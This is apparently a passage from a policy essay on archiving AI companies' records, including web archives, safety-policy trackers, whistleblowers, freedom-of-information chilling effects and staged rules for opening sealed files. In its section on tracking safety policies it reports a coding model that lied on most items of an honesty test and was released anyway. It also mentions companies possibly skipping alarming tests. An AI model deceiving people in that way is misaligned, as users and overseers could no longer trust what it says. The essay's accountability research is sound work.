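Outside collectors have the most independence from the company, but they can save only what is public. The largest is the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine has stored copies of web pages since 1996. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. One of the Archive's own data scientists found that the Wayback Machine had saved about 15 percent of the vanished pages in Pew's study. Those copies are valuable, but a page can disappear without anyone having saved it.

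Publishers can archive their own stories, but a third party's copy is harder to corrupt (Fortune, 2026). Publishers sometimes need these outside copies themselves. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, recalls a senior researcher at the *New York Times* telling him that the Wayback Machine held material the newspaper could not find in its own archives.

Even so, the *Times* now blocks the Internet Archive. A spokesperson quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* objected that the Wayback Machine gives everyone, including AI companies, unauthorised access to the newspaper's work. In April 2026 Fortune cited Wired's count of 241 sites blocking the Archive's crawler. By May, more than 340 local US news sites were limiting its access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*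 (2026). heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that some European media do the same.

The publishers acted mostly as a precaution. Andrew Deck, one of the Nieman Lab reporters, said that none of them could point to direct evidence that an AI company had taken their work through the Wayback Machine. They had some reason to worry, though, because in 2023 an AI company briefly knocked the Archive's servers offline with its requests for data. The Archive now limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for scraping.

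Blocking makes each publisher the sole custodian of its own stories. Losing local news could seriously damage the record of the AI transition, since local reporters cover matters such as council votes on data centres. The Archive and two journalism organisations plan to train 300 newsrooms in digital preservation by the end of 2027. The training will help prevent stories from being lost through neglect, but if the newsrooms keep the only copies, readers still won't be able to tell if a story has been quietly edited.

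Academic publishers have accepted a compromise that might suit newspapers better. CLOCKSS, a non-profit archive, keeps closed copies of journals at a dozen libraries around the world and opens a journal to everyone only if no publisher still offers it. A newspaper could deposit its stories in the same way without giving AI companies anything to scrape.

Volunteers and libraries have also copied government data. In early 2025, US agencies removed health pages and datasets to comply with orders from the new administration, and a federal judge made them restore some of the material. Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released copies of more than 311,000 datasets listed on the government's data portal. Such copies can prove what an agency used to publish. They would not show how officials assessed the invented company's notice unless the agency had published that assessment.

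### Tracking companies' safety policies

AI companies publish policies on which tests a model must pass before release, and can rewrite those policies at any time. If someone saves each version, an investigator can compare what the directors did with the policy in force on the day they voted.

Outsiders have caught several changes this way. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 commitments to the Biden administration from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) also reports the company's response that it still intended to honour them. Anthropic now has a page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. A month after the deletion, OpenAI revised its main safety policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version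 allowed OpenAI to release a very risky model if a competitor had already released a similar one. A former OpenAI researcher noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). OpenAI had left this out of its own list of changes.

The Midas Project also checks whether companies follow their policies. Gallagher describes some of its findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored much higher on a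 reasoning test. When asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the evaluations for an older model applied, then said that Google had carried out additional ones.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter regulation, so its interpretations call for some caution. But the rules and test scores are public, so anyone can judge whether xAI's rule exempted coding models. The Google case is harder to judge because outsiders have the spokesperson's statements but not the additional evaluations. In the invented case, a tracker might similarly prove that the release broke the company's published policy without showing whether the directors had read the memo.

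Trackers can also disappear. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection followed 48 services until it stopped on 1 December 2025. Students and researchers had started it for a university project, and volunteers took it over when the project ended. A smaller Open Terms Archive collection, run by a research group at the University of Bremen, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Copying 141 documents costs very little, so these collections need a permanent institution behind them more than a large budget.

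### What insiders can add

Employees can preserve or explain things that no tracker will record. Doing so is risky for them, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI gave few details and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

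The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

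Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the messages the researchers sent, the policy as it stood at the time and the investigation file. OpenAI holds at least the investigation file, and may reasonably argue that publishing these records would reveal the same sensitive information. An independent custodian with copies of all three could let a judge or an agreed arbitrator read them without making them public.

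In their open letter, the three fired researchers warned of a chilling effect on other staff (Dent 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

The researcher in the invented case faces a similar problem. The researcher could be fired for taking the memo home, but leaving it at work means trusting the company to keep it. Legislators could let employees deposit a sealed copy with an approved trustee and forbid companies from punishing them for it. Nobody outside the trustee would read the copy unless the rules for opening it allowed this, which would protect the company's secrets. An employee's selection can also mislead, for example by including the memo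 but not the reply that answered it, so the company should be able to add documents to the same deposit.

Interviews can fill some gaps that documents leave. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's oral history *The Scaling Era* collects conversations with AI researchers and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Demis Hassabis. *Between Hype and History* (2026), a review of the book from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that outsiders' written record of the industry is poor and that understanding it requires being in the room with the engineers.

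The interviews took place before anyone knew how the AI transition would turn out, so the speakers could not adjust their predictions to fit the result. But people who speak for publication choose what to reveal. A better source on the board's vote would be private interviews with each director within a few weeks, under a legally binding seal. If four directors remembered the researcher's objection and three did not, that would be useful evidence even without a transcript.

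### Whether people would stop writing things down

If directors expect an outside archive to receive their papers, they may settle everything important by telephone. Researchers have studied this "chilling effect" most closely under freedom of information laws.

Gilbert (2000), in *The Access to Information Act and Its Effect on Public Records Creators*, argued that Canada's 1983 law had led officials to limit what they recorded. Badgley and colleagues, archivists at Canada's National Archives, expected to find the same. They compared files from before and after 1983 in seven areas of government, assessing their volume, how comprehensive they were, how fully they described events, and how well the institution controlled them. The records had improved in central agencies such as the Treasury Board, which need detailed records of earlier decisions to review other departments' plans. Partly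 because of this study, a government task force concluded that there was no evidence the law had affected how officials created or managed records.

However, the study could examine only files that had reached the archive, so it could not have detected a decision that nobody wrote down. It also described a flagrant case in which the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with policy on blood products, decided unanimously in May 1989 to destroy the tapes and transcripts of its meetings so that nobody could request them.

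British researchers relied mainly on interviews. Robert Hazell of University College London summarised their findings in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015). His team had interviewed 100 people about the law's effects on central government. Ministers strongly believed there was a chilling effect, while officials' views were more balanced. Hazell found no strong evidence that the law had directly caused one, and thought that tighter resources and the move to electronic records had also worsened record-keeping. Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* says the researchers "looked hard" for a chilling effect and found none. According to openparliament.ca, Ben Worthy, who worked on the research, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that central government's records had improved slightly, but that there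 were isolated examples of thinner records in local government.

A decade later, Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, is still reassuring about officials but is more worried about politicians. Civil servants told the researchers they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. But an inquiry in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings about a failed energy scheme, to frustrate information requests. During the pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told colleagues he was deleting the messages in a group chat because "They can be captured in an FoI".

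The evidence suggests that people keep records when their work depends on them or when they would be blamed for not having them. The safety team in the invented case is like the Treasury Board, because engineers need old test results to test the next model. Its report would probably still exist under a stricter law. The executives are more like ministers. They can talk on their own phones, and a missing message rarely harms them, so the objection is much stronger for their chat thread.

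Another danger, suggested by an economic model by Argenziano and Weeds, is that people who fear disclosure may avoid gathering information. For example, a company might skip a test that could produce an alarming result. The argument is theoretical, but the incentive is plausible. Record-keeping rules can't preserve the results of tests that were never run, so they work best alongside rules that say which tests a company must run.

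Legislators can also reduce the chilling effect by choosing who can read the records and when. Freedom of information laws may expose a document within weeks, while a sealed deposit might not reach the public for decades. Secrecy alone won't persuade executives to write down what they could say aloud, so there also has to be a penalty for missing records. For example, if the law required a written reason for each major release, a regulator could block a company's next release until it supplied any missing reason.

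### Spies, trade secrets, cost and political control

A central archive of AI companies' most sensitive papers would attract foreign intelligence services. In 2015, for example, the United States disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check files on more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

Keeping more copies makes loss less likely but theft more likely. If each of four readable copies has an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a spy gets at least one is about 19 percent. Encrypting the copies and splitting the key among five custodians, any three of whom can rebuild it, would reduce this to about 0.1 percent, assuming the same 5 percent risk for each share. If each share also had a 5 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing too many to rebuild the key would be about 0.1 percent as well. Much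 of this protection would disappear if the custodians all used the same software. The archive should also leave out anything it doesn't need, including model weights, which are the most valuable target. The company can keep the weights itself and prove to outsiders that it still has them.

Companies will object that the papers contain trade secrets. That is a good argument for delaying release, because details of a training method may be worth billions this year and very little in ten years, but it is a weaker argument against any outside custody. Software suppliers already deposit source code with escrow agents, who release it to customers if the supplier fails. AI developers also accept some outside access for safety work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic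 and Google DeepMind. They call for secure access for independent third parties who evaluate models, and they include auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. They did not endorse an archive of board papers, and they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property when they describe safety research as a mutual interest.

Personal data is harder to handle, because a customer's medical question or a complaint about a colleague does not become harmless on the same schedule. Custodians could separate such passages when they receive a document and keep them closed for the lifetime of the person concerned. They could then open the rest, such as a memo's technical argument, much earlier.

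The files would cost little to store, but the archive would need paid staff for decades to check deposits, renew time-stamps and answer requests. An archive with an annual budget of $1 million, roughly what the Guatemalan police archive had before its cuts, would need an endowment of about $33 million if it spent 3 percent a year. The largest AI companies could afford that. They should pay when they make each deposit, because an archive that relied on their annual donations could lose its income just as an inquiry began.

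Whoever gains power during the AI transition could take control of the archive, which is the hardest objection to answer. A government could close it, or search it for evidence against opponents while keeping its own files shut. Foreign copies and split keys make this harder, but they depend on foreign governments with their own interests. A rival state might, for example, open a deposit early to embarrass an American company. Custodians should therefore come from countries that are unlikely to cooperate in abusing the archive, and no single country should hold enough key shares to open a file or block its opening. If one government came to dominate all of those countries, any custody arrangement would probably fail.

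### Rules for opening the files

With a fixed opening date, nobody has to decide whether a document has become safe to read, and people know in advance how long their words will stay private. But no single date suits everyone. Britain's rule that most government papers open after 20 years works for historians, but people injured by the invented company's model would need the memo within months.

A court order can come much sooner and applies to a specific dispute. But somebody has to bring a case and know enough to ask for the right documents. A public list of the deposits, with dates and neutral descriptions, would help them know what to ask for.

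A triggering event opens the file automatically. For an AI company, triggers could include a death that the model caused, the company's bankruptcy, and its sale. A regulator or a judge could decide whether a trigger has occurred. The company should not decide, because it could classify a serious incident as minor. Another useful trigger would be the company's failure to produce its own copy on request, because destroying that copy would then open the file.

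Triggers make it harder to predict when a document will open. In the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript* (2016), a member of the British commission raised a similar concern about papers that open as soon as a decision is made. She suggested that ministers and officials might be unable to tell, while still deliberating, which papers these would be. The information commissioner, Christopher Graham, replied that everybody understood that papers would be published eventually, possibly before the 20 years were up. Company directors already face similar uncertainty, because a lawsuit can expose their emails at any time.

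Staged access combines these rules. For the invented company, it might work like this:

| Stage | Who could read | What they could read |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Everyone | A list of the eight documents, with their hashes |
| After a triggering event or court order | The court, regulator or inquiry concerned | All eight documents |
| After five years | Approved researchers who agree to protect personal data | Everything except details that would help someone misuse a model |
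| After 20 years | Everyone | Everything except passages that a judge has kept closed |

The exceptions need tight limits. Hazell told the commission that some countries had exempted all Cabinet papers from disclosure, and that officials there sometimes attached unrelated information to Cabinet papers to make it exempt. A company could do the same if the rules permanently closed every document marked "security" or "legal advice". The company should have to justify each closed passage, and the passage should open unless a judge renews the closure every few years.
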